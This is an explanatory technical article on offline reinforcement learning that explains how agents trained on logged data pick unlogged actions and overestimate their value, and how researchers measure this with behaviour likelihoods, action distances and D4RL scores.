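# How researchers measure whether offline reinforcement learning agents choose actions outside their data and overestimate their value

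## Why an agent trained on logged data prefers actions the data lack

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed log of past behaviour, such as hospital treatment records, driving data or a robot's recorded movements. This is useful because trial and error on patients or public roads is expensive and dangerous, while logs of what doctors and drivers did often already exist. But the agent can settle on an action that nobody in the log took, because it gives that action a high estimated value that no data support. It can't try the action during training to check the estimate. Since about 2018, researchers have developed ways to measure how often trained agents do this and how much harm results.

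### States, actions, Q-values and support

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions for newcomers. At each step the agent observes a state s (for a simulated robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an action a (the torques at those joints), receives a numerical reward r, and arrives in a next state s′. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

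The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action once and then following the policy. Most of the agents discussed here contain two neural networks, a critic that estimates Q-values and an actor that chooses actions. Training alternates between updating the critic's estimates to match the actor's current behaviour and shifting the actor towards the actions with the highest estimates.

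An online agent collects its data with its latest policy. An off-policy agent also keeps data from its earlier policies in a growing buffer. An offline agent trains on a fixed dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′) and interacts with the environment only after training ends. The policy that produced the logged actions is called the behaviour policy, written β. It may be a single controller, a mixture of several, or a group of people. Its action probabilities are usually unknown, so researchers who need them fit a model to the log.

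The support of β in a state is the set of actions to which β gives non-zero probability there. For continuous actions such as torques this definition needs help, because a bell curve gives every torque some density, however tiny, and nothing would ever lie outside it. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, therefore use a threshold ε and require that

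β(a|s) ≤ ε ⟹ π(a|s) = 0.

The agent never takes an action whose probability or density under the behaviour policy is ε or less. Choosing ε requires judgement, because a high threshold rules out rare but useful actions and a low one allows actions with almost no examples in the log.

An action outside the support is an out-of-support action; papers often call it "out-of-distribution" or "OOD". An action can be missing from the log without being out-of-support. A log of a million steps contains only a tiny fraction of all possible torques, and an action that no row records exactly may still be typical of β. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, also limit the term to actions at states in the dataset, since training visits no others. Reaching a state that the log lacks is a separate problem that arises when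 the trained agent runs.

### Where the unlogged action enters

The critic learns by bootstrapping, which means that its training targets contain its own estimates. For each logged transition, training pulls Q(s, a) towards the Bellman target:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the current policy picks in s′.

The log supplies the state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, while the actor supplies the next action a′. An algorithm could use the logged next action instead, but, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) explains, the critic would then learn the value of the behaviour policy, and the goal is usually to do better than that policy.

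Suppose the next state has two logged actions with true values of 10 and 8, and the critic estimates both correctly. A third action, absent from the log, has a true value of 2, but the critic extrapolates from other data and estimates it at 15. The actor picks the action with the highest estimate, so with a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99, the target becomes 1 + 0.99 × 15 = 15.85. The best logged action would have given a target of 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.90. An agent that took the third action would actually get 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98.

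Training then fits the logged pair (s, a) to 15.85. The error began at an action nobody took and has now spread to one that somebody did take. One step further back, again with a reward of 1, the target is 16.69 where the agent would really get 3.95. In the 2019 paper, Kumar and colleagues put this accumulation into an inequality. Let ζₖ be the total error of the Q-values after k rounds of training and δₖ the error that round k adds by failing to fit its own target. Then

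ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)].

The inherited part shrinks only by the factor γ at each step back. At 0.99 it takes 69 steps to halve.

This can happen even if the critic does not overestimate on average. If its errors on twenty unlogged actions are spread evenly around zero, the actor still selects the action with the highest estimate, and that estimate is probably too high. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) likewise argues that extrapolation can err in either direction, and that maximisation turns this noise into lasting overestimation.

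### Three sources of extrapolation error

In a paper first circulated in 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues coined the term "extrapolation error" for errors in the estimated value of state-action pairs that the data do not cover. They trace it to three causes.

Missing data causes the error in the example. When the log contains nothing close to (s′, a′), the value estimate for that pair depends on how the network happens to generalise, and it can be arbitrarily bad.

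Model bias arises when the same action can lead to different next states. The true target averages over all the possible next states, but the log holds only those that occurred. If someone took a risky action once and it turned out well, the log records only the good outcome, so the critic overvalues the action even though the data include it.

Even when data are sufficient, the critic is trained on the behaviour policy's mix of actions rather than the agent's, a problem called training mismatch. Training samples the log uniformly, so the critic fits best for the actions the behaviour policy took most often. If the agent favours actions that policy seldom took, it relies on estimates that carried little weight in the fit. Reweighting the samples towards the agent's preferences does not help if the log lacks the actions it prefers.

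For a small environment with countable states, the paper defines extrapolation error exactly, as the policy's true Q-value minus the Q-value computed from the log alone, so overestimation makes the error negative. If the environment is deterministic, the error is zero for every reward function if and only if the policy visits only state-action pairs that the log contains, and one example of each pair is enough. If the environment is stochastic, even a policy that stays within the log may need unlimited data to eliminate the error, because model bias remains.

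### Why a fixed log leaves the error in place

An online agent in the example would make the same mistake at first. It would take the third action, receive something near 2 and store the result, and the next updates would lower the estimate from 15 until the action worth 10 ranked first. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the error can even be useful online, because an inflated estimate leads the agent to collect data where its estimates are poor. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) also describes this correction and its absence in offline training.

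This happens because the update uses the estimate for the third action to compute targets for other state-action pairs, but no row of the log provides a target for that estimate. The estimate may drift as the network learns about neighbouring actions, and nothing in the training corrects it towards 2.

Logging more data of the same kind does not solve the problem either. In 2019, Kumar and colleagues enlarged a log of expert behaviour and found that the Q-values were still enormous and the returns still poor. The added data contained more of the expert's actions but still none of the actions the agent preferred. Expert data are a hard case in this respect. Fujimoto and colleagues found that the Q-values of DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, diverged on such a log, growing past any return the task allows.

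### What the main algorithms restrict

Several remedies constrain the policy. A distribution constraint keeps the agent's action probabilities close to those of the behaviour policy, while a support constraint only keeps its actions within the behaviour policy's support, however improbable they are there. BCQ, by Fujimoto and colleagues, restricts the agent to actions proposed by a generative model of the log, with a small bounded adjustment. BEAR (Kumar and colleagues, 2019) limits the statistical discrepancy between the policy's sampled actions and the logged ones to a fixed threshold, using a measure meant to approximate a match of supports. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced TD3+BC, a deliberately small change to the online algorithm TD3 that adds a penalty to the actor's objective for distance from the logged action. SPOT (2022) penalises the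 actor for actions that have low density under an explicit density model of the log.

Other algorithms are pessimistic, lowering value estimates where data are thin without explicitly constraining the policy. CQL, from the 2020 paper by Kumar and colleagues, trains the critic to lower the Q-values of actions the policy favours and raise those of logged actions, so that under suitable settings it underestimates the policy's expected value. COMBO, from 2021, applies a similar penalty to state-action pairs generated by a learned simulator of the environment. SAC-N computes its target from the lowest estimate among N critics, and EDAC adds a term that makes the critics differ more, so it needs fewer of them. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021), which introduced both, SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics on one group of tasks and EDAC fewer than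 50. Taking the minimum helps because the critics' estimates tend to differ for actions missing from the data. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the minimum as a conservative estimate that slows the spread of overestimated values.

IQL takes the most direct approach, training the critic only on state-action pairs in the log. It uses expectile regression, a form of averaging that gives more weight to better outcomes, to estimate the value of the best action supported by the data without ever evaluating the critic on an unlogged action.

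### Departure, error and cost

Researchers have to test whether any of these restrictions works, and a measurement can provide evidence in three ways that are easy to confuse.

Researchers can measure whether an agent chooses actions outside its data without using Q-values. They either compute the behaviour likelihood, which is the probability or density that a fitted model of the behaviour policy β assigns to the agent's chosen action, or measure how far that action is from logged actions.

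To check whether the value estimate is wrong for actions the data lack, researchers usually measure the value gap, which is the predicted value minus the discounted return the agent goes on to collect. A positive gap means overestimation.

Researchers can tell whether the error lowers the agent's return only by running the agent and comparing its return with what a better choice could have produced.

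In the worked example, all three answers are yes because the agent picks the unlogged action, overestimates its value by 13 and gets 2 when it could have had 10. Small changes to the numbers can change some of the answers without changing the others. If the unlogged action is truly worth 12, the agent still departs from the log and overestimates the action by 3, but it does better than anything in the log. If the critic estimates the bad action at 9 instead of 15, the estimate is still 7 too high but does no harm in that state, because the actor takes the action worth 10. If the unlogged action is truly worth 15, as estimated, choosing it is the kind of improvement that people hope for when they train an agent instead of copying the log.

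An agent that never leaves the support of its data can still have a large value gap because of model bias or training mismatch. An agent with accurate values can also earn a poor return if its constraint rules out all the good actions. A poor score therefore does not by itself establish that out-of-support actions caused it, and a low behaviour likelihood is evidence only that the agent has departed from the data.

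### D4RL, its datasets and its scores

Much of the evidence comes from one benchmark, *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). It provides logged datasets for simulated control tasks along with the simulators, so researchers can run a trained agent and measure the reward it actually receives. With data from a live system, measuring this would require new experiments or statistical estimates that Fu and colleagues judged not yet reliable enough.

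The most commonly used tasks are Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, in each of which a simulated body must learn to move forward. Other tasks involve mazes, a kitchen, driving, and a robotic hand that turns a pen or hammers a nail. A dataset's name indicates who produced the actions. The sizes below are from the 2020 release.

| Dataset type | Source of the logged actions | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A randomly initialised policy | 1 million |
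| Medium | A policy whose training stopped early | 1 million |
| Medium-replay | Everything in the buffer up to the medium level | About 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Medium-expert | Equal parts expert and weaker data | 2 million |
| Expert (hand tasks) | A fully trained policy | 500,000 to 1 million |
| Human (hand tasks) | 25 human demonstrations per task | 5,000 to about 11,300 |
| Cloned (hand tasks) | Half demonstrations, half a policy that imitates them | 500,000 to 1 million |

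These types differ greatly in support. A random log covers a wide range of actions but records poor performance, whereas an expert log covers a narrow range of good actions and contains almost no mistakes. In their 2019 experiments, which predate D4RL but used similar data, Kumar and colleagues found that an unconstrained algorithm often did well on random data but failed on near-optimal data. This would be expected if out-of-support actions are the main problem, because a random policy tries almost every action.

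D4RL reports results on a common scale:

score = 100 × (agent's return − random return) / (expert's return − random return).

A D4RL score of 0 corresponds to the average return of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random, and 100 to that of an expert for the task. On HalfCheetah, the expert's return is 12,135, and a policy that imitates the medium dataset gets a return of about 4,196, which is a score of 36.1. Scores can fall below 0 or above 100. They are computed from undiscounted returns, so they can't be compared directly with Q-values. The score helps show how much performance suffers, but it doesn't measure how far the agent's actions depart from the data or how wrong its value estimates are, so papers that address those questions need additional measurements.

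*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) still calls D4RL the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, although its original datasets depend on software that nobody maintains. Younis and colleagues regenerated many of its tasks on current simulators, and the new data are similar but not identical to the old. Their separate collection of locomotion datasets uses stronger experts, with 1.34 times the D4RL expert's return on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d, so a score of 100 there represents a higher return than a 100 in D4RL. They report each algorithm's best checkpoint, because methods such as TD3+BC and CQL can diverge late in training on narrow data. An algorithm can therefore score well even if its critic's values diverged later in the same run.

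## How likely the chosen actions were under the logged behaviour

Two agents can earn the same D4RL score even though only one stays close to its logged data, and behaviour likelihood distinguishes them. Researchers can compute it at logged states without running the agent in its environment, so they can use it even where a trial run could harm someone.

### From a fitted model to a share of actions

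A full measurement has five steps:

1. Fit a model of β to most of the logged state-action pairs and hold back the rest.
2. Take states from the log and compute the action that the trained agent would choose in each. An agent that chooses at random needs several samples per state.
3. Compute the log of the probability or density that the model assigns to each of these actions.
4. Score the held-back logged actions in the same way and set a cutoff from their scores, for instance the value that 1% of them fall below.
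5. Report the share of the agent's actions that score below the cutoff.

The cutoff comes from held-back actions because a flexible model tends to give its training pairs higher densities than new pairs from the same policy. A cutoff based on the training pairs would be too high and would reject some ordinary behaviour. If 1% of the held-back actions fall below the cutoff, an agent that copied β perfectly would also have about 1% of its actions below it, so only a larger share is evidence that the agent departs from β.

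A log rarely contains the same continuous state twice, so the model has to generalise across states. *Learning from Sparse Offline Datasets via Conservative Density Estimation* (2024) points out that such a dataset provides only one action for each state. Its method trains a Gaussian policy to imitate the logged actions and uses the policy's standard deviation in each state as the width of the region the data cover.

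### Log-densities and cutoffs in one dimension

Suppose that the action is a single torque and the model is Gaussian, with a mean and a standard deviation σ that depend on the state. If the agent's action lies z standard deviations from the mean, then

log β(a|s) = −log σ − ½ log 2π − ½ z².

With σ = 0.1, the log-density at the mean is 2.30 − 0.92 = +1.38, which corresponds to a density of 3.99 per unit of torque. It is not a log-probability, which can never be above 0. The probability of an action within 0.01 of the mean is only about 8%.

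The absolute level of a log-density means little because it depends on the units and the number of action dimensions, so a cutoff that suits one task can't be carried over to another. If an engineer recorded the same torques on a scale ten times as large, the log-density for each torque would fall by 2.30 although the agent's behaviour had not changed. Log-densities of independent action dimensions also add up, so a Gaussian over six joints with σ = 0.1 at each has a peak log-density of +8.30.

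Even within one task, a fixed cutoff is stricter in some states than in others. In the state where σ is 0.1, a cutoff of −3 lies 2.96 standard deviations from the mean. In a state where σ is 0.5, the log-density peaks at only −0.23, and the same cutoff lies 2.36 standard deviations from the mean. The behaviour policy's own actions would fall below the cutoff about 0.3% of the time in the first state and nearly 2% of the time in the second. An agent that visits many states where the logged actions vary widely can therefore look worse than one that visits few such states, even if both copy β.

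One remedy is to subtract the log-density at the peak. For a Gaussian this leaves −½z², where z is the action's distance from the mean in standard deviations, so a cutoff allows the same number of standard deviations in every state. However, the result no longer matches the definition of support that uses a single density threshold ε.

### Why an average hides the worst actions

Two agents can have the same average log-density even if only one of them chooses actions outside the support. Suppose 95 of one agent's 100 actions have a log-density of +1 and the other 5 have −20, while all 100 of a second agent's actions have −0.05. The first agent's average is (95 − 100) / 100 = −0.05, the same as the second's. With a cutoff of −3, 5% of the first agent's actions are outside the support and none of the second's are. Those 5% matter because extrapolation error can enter the training targets through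 such actions.

A low percentile is more informative than the mean but can be sensitive to small changes in the data. In this example, the 5th percentile is exactly at the edge of the bad group, so it would be close to −20 with six bad actions in a hundred and +1 with four. The share of actions below the cutoff would change only from 6% to 4%, but it doesn't show how far below the cutoff those actions lie. Plotting the whole distribution avoids both problems.

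Training rules that constrain an average have the same weakness. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SPOT, starts by requiring even the agent's least likely action across all states to have a log-density above the threshold. This would impose a huge or infinite number of constraints, so the paper constrains the average over logged states instead. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same substitution for the same reason. An agent with the 95-and-5 pattern would satisfy a required average of −0.1 and still take one action in twenty far outside the support.

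### What each kind of model can compute

A Gaussian model gives an exact log-density, but it has only one peak. Suppose drivers in a log steer around an obstacle by −0.5 or +0.5, equally often and with a standard deviation of 0.05 around each. A single Gaussian fitted to these actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.50. It assigns a log-density of −0.23 to driving straight ahead, which no driver did, and −0.73 to steering by −0.5 or +0.5. The true two-peaked distribution assigns about −48 to driving straight ahead and +1.38 to steering by either amount.

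A variational autoencoder, or VAE, can represent several peaks. It generates an action from a hidden random vector h, so the density of an action is an integral over every h that could have produced it. Nobody can compute that integral directly, and researchers use a lower bound instead:

log p(a|s) ≥ E[log p(a|h, s)] − KL(q(h|a, s) ‖ p(h|s)).

Here q is a second network's estimate of which h produced the action, and the expectation is over samples from q. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. The bound is lower than the model's true log-density by the KL divergence between q and the correct distribution of h. Wu and colleagues tighten the bound by drawing L samples of h, averaging the ratios p(a, h|s) / q(h|a, s), and taking the log. They train SPOT with L = 1, because 5 or 10 samples gave similar returns, but use L = 500 when they measure the trained agent.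 A loose bound can make an action look less likely than it is under the model. q may fit worst for unusual actions, because it was trained only on logged ones.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to logged actions. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the model's training loss as a stand-in for the negative log-density. They add noise to the agent's action, have the network predict that noise, and average the squared error over different noise levels. A large error suggests an action unlike those in the log. This proxy has its own scale and needs its own cutoff, because a squared error is never negative and its negation therefore cannot reach the +1.38 of the Gaussian example. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) also uses a diffusion model, sorting actions by reconstruction error without computing a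 likelihood.

Flow models give a density that is exact except for numerical error. A flow carries a random starting point w to an action along a learned velocity field v, and

log p(a|s) = log q(w) − ∫₀¹ ∇·v dt,

where q is now the density of the starting points and the integral records how much the flow spreads out or compresses nearby points on the way. To score an agent's action under a behaviour flow, a researcher runs the flow backwards from the action to find w. Zhang, So and colleagues (2026), in *LASER*, use this relation to express the entropy, or spread, of their agent's own policy, and do not use it to score the agent's actions against the log.

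Even an exact density comes from a fitted model, which may describe β badly. When Wu and colleagues replaced SPOT's VAE with a Gaussian, the average score fell from 86.9 to 77.7 on HalfCheetah medium-expert and from 99.3 to 79.9 on Hopper medium-expert. These logs mix two policies, so a model with one peak fits them poorly. But the Gaussian did better on Hopper medium, at 96.6 against 86.0, and returns are only indirect evidence about densities. Han and colleagues tested the models directly by adding random noise to logged actions and checking whether the log-densities fell. On Walker2d medium and medium-replay, the VAE's scores for the perturbed actions did not fall as much as they should have, while the Gaussian better separated perturbed actions from logged ones. An agent measured with that VAE could appear to stay inside the support when it did not. The same test is an easy check to run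 before any measurement, provided the noise is large enough to take the actions outside the support.

### Relative probabilities for discrete actions

With a finite set of actions, a classifier trained to predict the logged action gives each action an exact probability under the model, so there is no problem of units. A fixed cutoff can still exclude every action in a state. If the behaviour policy picks evenly among 18 actions, for example, each has a probability of about 5.6%, which is below a 10% cutoff.

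Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, avoid this in a discrete version of BCQ by comparing each action with the most likely one. The agent may choose an action only if

G(a|s) / max over â of G(â|s) > τ,

where G is the fitted model. They set τ to 0.3. If the model's probabilities for four actions are 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08, the ratios are 1, 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16, and the agent chooses between the first two by Q-value. In the state with 18 equal actions, every ratio is 1 and all remain available. At τ = 0 the rule excludes nothing with a positive probability and the algorithm becomes ordinary Q-learning. As τ approaches 1, only the most likely action survives and the agent imitates the log.

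The number of actions a given τ allows depends on the log. Fujimoto and colleagues tested discrete BCQ on nine Atari games with three seeds (independent training runs), using 10 million transitions from one partly trained DQN agent. DQN is a standard algorithm that learns a Q-value for each discrete action. The agent took random actions 20% of the time in four-fifths of its episodes and 0.1% of the time in the rest. In a game with 18 actions, this gives its preferred action a probability of about 85% and each of the others about 1%. All 18 are strictly within the support, but a perfectly fitted model with τ = 0.3 would allow only the preferred one. This is consistent with their finding that on most games discrete BCQ only matched the DQN agent without its random actions, which they describe as closer to robust imitation.

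A rule of this kind makes the final share of excluded actions zero when measured by G. That result doesn't show whether G is accurate, so an independent check needs a second model.

### What SPOT's authors measured on trained agents

SPOT's actor minimises

−Q(s, π(s)) − λ log β̂(π(s)|s),

where β̂ is the VAE's density estimate and λ sets the strength of the constraint. (In practice the Q-value is also divided by its average size.) Wu and colleagues trained agents on D4RL's locomotion tasks with λ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, computed the agents' actions at logged states, and plotted the distribution of their log-densities. With a small λ, agents were much more likely to choose actions of low density. With a large λ they kept to high-density actions. On Walker2d medium, training failed at 0.05 and 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to too loose a constraint.

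They then compared SPOT with plain imitation and four other constrained methods on the medium and medium-replay datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. One of these methods, PLAS, chooses a point in a generative model's latent space and decodes it into an action. They varied one setting per method to weaken or strengthen the constraint, and ran each comparison method with three seeds.

| Method | Setting varied | Values | Direction of a stronger constraint |
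|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Largest adjustment to a proposed action | 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 | Smaller |
| BEAR | Allowed discrepancy from logged actions | 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 | Smaller |
| PLAS | Largest latent action | 1, 2, 3 | Smaller |
| TD3+BC | Weight on the Q-value | 1, 2.5, 4 | Smaller |
| SPOT | Weight λ on the log-density | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | Larger |

Wu and colleagues used the 5th percentile of each agent's log-densities to measure the strength of the constraint it satisfied, and plotted this against the agent's return. BEAR satisfied a looser constraint than the others, although its designers had aimed to match supports. BEAR was also unstable, and the comparison leaves out its failed runs. At a given 5th percentile, SPOT's returns were at least as good as those of its rivals. Wu and colleagues published the densities only as plots, so the comparison ranks the methods but doesn't give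 exact percentiles or the share of actions below a cutoff.

The comparison also favours SPOT in one respect, because its actor learns to raise the density estimate of the same VAE that the measurement uses, though the measurement takes more samples. If the VAE wrongly gives some actions a high density, SPOT's training pushes the agent towards those actions and the measurement then counts them as likely. The other methods do not use this estimate in training. Scoring every agent with a separately fitted model would be fairer.

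The comparison also assumes that agents satisfying the same density constraint run the same risk of extrapolation error, an assumption Wu and colleagues state openly. Density alone can't confirm this, since it contains no information about the critic.

### What papers from 2025 and 2026 report

*Beyond Penalization* comes closest to reporting what share of actions fall inside the data. At each training iteration, it classifies the policy's actions in a batch of 256 as inside or outside the data. The share inside rose during training on every dataset shown. It was highest on medium-replay, lower on medium and lowest on medium-expert, where the support is narrower. This ordering is plausible, but the classification depends on the diffusion proxy and its cutoff. Each share also comes from a single batch, so if the true share outside were 5%, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points.

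Han and colleagues' algorithm, ACPO, computes the average log-likelihood of the agent's actions under the logged behaviour throughout training and uses it to adjust λ, the weight on the constraint. The weight rises when the average is below its target and falls when it is above. The published curves show λ and the returns but not the likelihood. On six datasets, λ typically rose early in training and fell later, which implies that the agent's actions were on average less likely than the target at first and more likely afterwards. Because the algorithm adjusts λ using only the average, the curves can't show whether the agent still chose some very unlikely actions.

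Gao and colleagues train their algorithm, OSC, on something very close to the share of actions whose log-density is above the cutoff. Its penalty aims to maximise the probability that the policy's action passes the cutoff, with no preference among actions that pass. This sharp boundary makes the density model's errors matter more. In SPOT, a small error in the estimated log-density changes the penalty slightly, whereas in OSC it can switch almost the whole penalty on or off. When Gao and colleagues combined OSC's penalty with a VAE, the results were poor on many datasets, so they chose a diffusion model. The paper asserts that OSC agents stay inside the support, as the training rule intends, but does not measure this. It reports returns, mostly over ten seeds, and the effects of changing the cutoff and other settings, but not the share of the trained agent's actions that ended up above the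 cutoff.

The paper includes a small experiment on action probabilities that shows why a higher likelihood is not always better. An agent must cross a grid by moving right or down, and the behaviour policy becomes less likely to choose the correct move as it nears the goal. A version of SPOT adapted to this grid chose well where the correct move was more common in the log but failed where it was less common. If the correct move has a probability of 0.1 and the wrong one 0.9, both are within the support at a cutoff of 0.05. However, SPOT's penalty, before multiplying by λ, is 2.30 for the correct move and 0.11 for the wrong one. An agent that took the correct move would therefore have a lower average likelihood while staying within the support.

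*Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares chosen and logged actions visually. It uses t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two, to plot 51,200 logged actions beside 51,200 from each of three agents, trained with BCQ, TD3+BC and the paper's own method, MCRQ, on two HalfCheetah datasets. On the random dataset, it describes almost all of BCQ's actions and most of TD3+BC's as out-of-distribution. On medium-replay, all three methods' actions match the logged ones well. But the plots compare actions without their states, so an action that is common in the log as a whole can look in-distribution even when it was never logged in the state where the agent chose it. Separate clusters may also mean only that an agent uses logged kinds of action in different proportions, which a support constraint permits.

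*LASER* is designed to keep the agent's actions within the support of the logged data. A flow decoder learns to turn points in a ball in latent space into logged actions, and the agent may choose only points inside that ball, so all its actions are in the support if the decoder is accurate. Zhang and colleagues test the agent in 40 settings from OGBench, a newer benchmark of simulated movement and manipulation tasks, but do not report how likely its chosen actions were under the logged behaviour. They acknowledge that the agent inherits any out-of-support errors the decoder makes. Scoring the actions with the same decoder would not reveal those errors, because the flow gives positive density to everything it can generate from the ball.

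They do measure how often a related method, ReFORM, proposes steps outside its latent ball. On five tasks in which a robot arm moves two cubes, with clean and noisy data for each, between 97.4% and 99.0% of the proposed steps fell outside the ball before correction. The averages cover three seeds and 50 episodes per seed. The latent constraint is evidently active almost all the time, but keeping a point inside the ball does not ensure that the data support the action decoded from it.

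## How far the chosen actions lie from logged ones

Errors in the density model can distort a behaviour likelihood, so researchers also use two measurements that don't require a density model. The first is the distance between the agent's action and logged actions. The second is how much several learned models of the environment differ in their predictions of what the action would do.

### Distance to the action logged in the same state

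The simplest version takes a row (s, a) from the log, computes the action â that the agent would choose in s, and averages the squared distance over many rows:

d² = E[‖â − a‖²], with (s, a) drawn from the log and â from π(·|s).

If an agent's chosen action differs from the logged one by 0.1 at each of six joints, the squared distance between them is 0.06. This distance grows with the number of joints, so researchers should divide it by that number when comparing agents with different bodies.

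Let m(s) be the agent's average action in a state and b(s) the average logged action. For independent draws, the expected squared distance in that state is

‖m(s) − b(s)‖² + spread of π + spread of β,

where the spread is the variance summed over the action's dimensions. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, derive this for an agent without randomness, for which the spread of π is zero. The spread of β is a floor that no agent can get below, however closely it follows the data.

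Mean squared distance can favour bad actions when the log contains several good ones for the same state. In the earlier example of drivers who steer around an obstacle by −0.5 or +0.5, an agent that drives straight into the obstacle gets 0.2525, which is the variance of the drivers' steering and the lowest distance possible. An agent that always steers by +0.5 gets 0.5025, and a perfect copy of the drivers gets 0.505. Each row of the log contains only one action, so the measurement counts an alternative within the support as far away. It works best on logs where the behaviour policy had one usual action per state.

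### The distance histograms for SAC-N and EDAC

An, Moon and colleagues used this measurement in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*. They trained agents for 3 million steps on the medium datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, sampled 500,000 rows from each dataset, and plotted histograms of the distances for EDAC, SAC-N, CQL, SAC-2 and a random policy. SAC-2 is the online algorithm SAC with its usual two critics. The paper's formula squares the distance, but its appendix describes the unsquared distance. The paper also gives no averages, so the plots are more useful for comparing agents than for determining how large the distances are.

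SAC-N and EDAC chose from a wider range of actions than CQL did. Their D4RL scores, averaged over four seeds, were also higher:

| Dataset | EDAC | SAC-N | CQL | SAC-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 65.9 | 67.5 | 46.9 | 55.2 |
| Hopper medium | 101.6 | 100.3 | 61.9 | 0.8 |
| Walker2d medium | 92.5 | 87.9 | 79.5 | −0.3 |

The CQL scores come from An and colleagues' own runs. SAC-N and EDAC also beat the 86.6 that the original CQL paper reported on Hopper medium. Across the wider set of D4RL locomotion datasets, they matched or beat earlier methods.

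An and colleagues attribute the wider range to a penalty that depends on how confident the critics are, so the penalty for an unlogged action is small if the critics agree about it. They checked part of this explanation during training with ten critics on HalfCheetah medium. The gap between the average and the lowest estimate stayed much larger for random actions than for actions from the behaviour policy. However, uniformly random torques are an easy case, so the test doesn't establish that the critics were right about the particular distant actions that the trained agents preferred. How many of those actions were outside the support can't be determined from the histograms.

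### Distance to actions logged in similar states

A fairer measurement compares the agent's action with several logged ones and keeps the smallest distance. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a neighbourhood of this kind for training. It contains every action within a distance ε of any action that the log records in that state. Continuous states almost never repeat exactly, so *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (2026) instead looks up the k nearest logged states. Combining these ideas gives

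dₖ(s, â) = min of ‖â − aᵢ‖ over the k logged states nearest to s.

With 20 neighbours, the measurement would correctly rank steering by +0.5 as closer to the drivers' actions than driving straight ahead. Steering by +0.5 would almost always be close to one of those actions, while driving straight ahead would be about 0.4 from the nearest.

Comparing an action with those logged in the k nearest states still requires a sensible distance between states. If a state contains joint angles and speeds in different units, the quantities with larger values determine which states count as neighbours. A large k also includes states where a different action was right, while a small k can miss alternative actions. Ignoring the state is worse, as in the t-SNE plots that compared actions alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes code for the mean distance to the k nearest logged actions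 but advises readers to take the state into account in real systems.

Alles, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used nearest neighbours to compare actions generated by their algorithm, C-LAP, with logged ones. Like PLAS, C-LAP chooses a latent point and decodes it into an action. They picked one trajectory at random from the Hopper expert dataset. For each step, they found the 20 nearest observations in the whole dataset and the actions logged with them. They generated actions for those observations by sampling latent points from the model's prior, its learned distribution of latent actions in each state, and decoding them. They grouped the steps into stretches from take-off to landing, fitted one normal distribution to the logged actions and another to the generated actions in each stretch, and plotted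 the two side by side.

Alles and colleagues present the plots as evidence that generated actions stay close to the data, but they don't report a numerical distance. A normal curve would also not show a second peak. Hopper expert is a narrow dataset, so it should be easy to imitate.

More importantly, the checked samples come from the prior, not the trained policy. The policy may choose any point within a set number of standard deviations of the prior's mean in each of 12 latent dimensions. On Hopper expert this limit is 0.5, so the farthest permitted point is 1.7 standard deviations from the mean overall, closer than a typical prior sample, which is about 3.5 away. On several other datasets the limit is 3, and the farthest permitted point is 10.4 away, where the prior almost never produces a sample. Checking prior samples therefore provides little evidence about how the decoder behaves at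 that distance. When Alles and colleagues raised the limit to 10 on Walker2d, training collapsed.

### Which actor to measure

The actor that supplies the next action a′ for the training targets matters as much as the deployed actor. In most algorithms, the two are nearly the same network. Choi and colleagues separated them by training a chain of actors based on TD3+BC. The first actor stays close to the logged actions and supplies a′. Each later actor stays close to the one before it, and only the last is deployed. The researchers measured the root-mean-square distance per action dimension from the next logged action on nine D4RL datasets, with five constraint settings and two seeds.

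The deployed actor was farther from the logged actions than the actor that supplied the targets, by a median ratio of 1.37 in chains of four and 1.30 in chains of three. The true difference is probably larger, because both distances include the spread of the logged actions. For example, if that spread contributes 0.04 to each squared distance and the target actor's offset from the average logged action adds 0.01 to its squared distance, a ratio of 1.37 means that the deployed actor is about 2.3 times as far from the average logged action as the target actor is.

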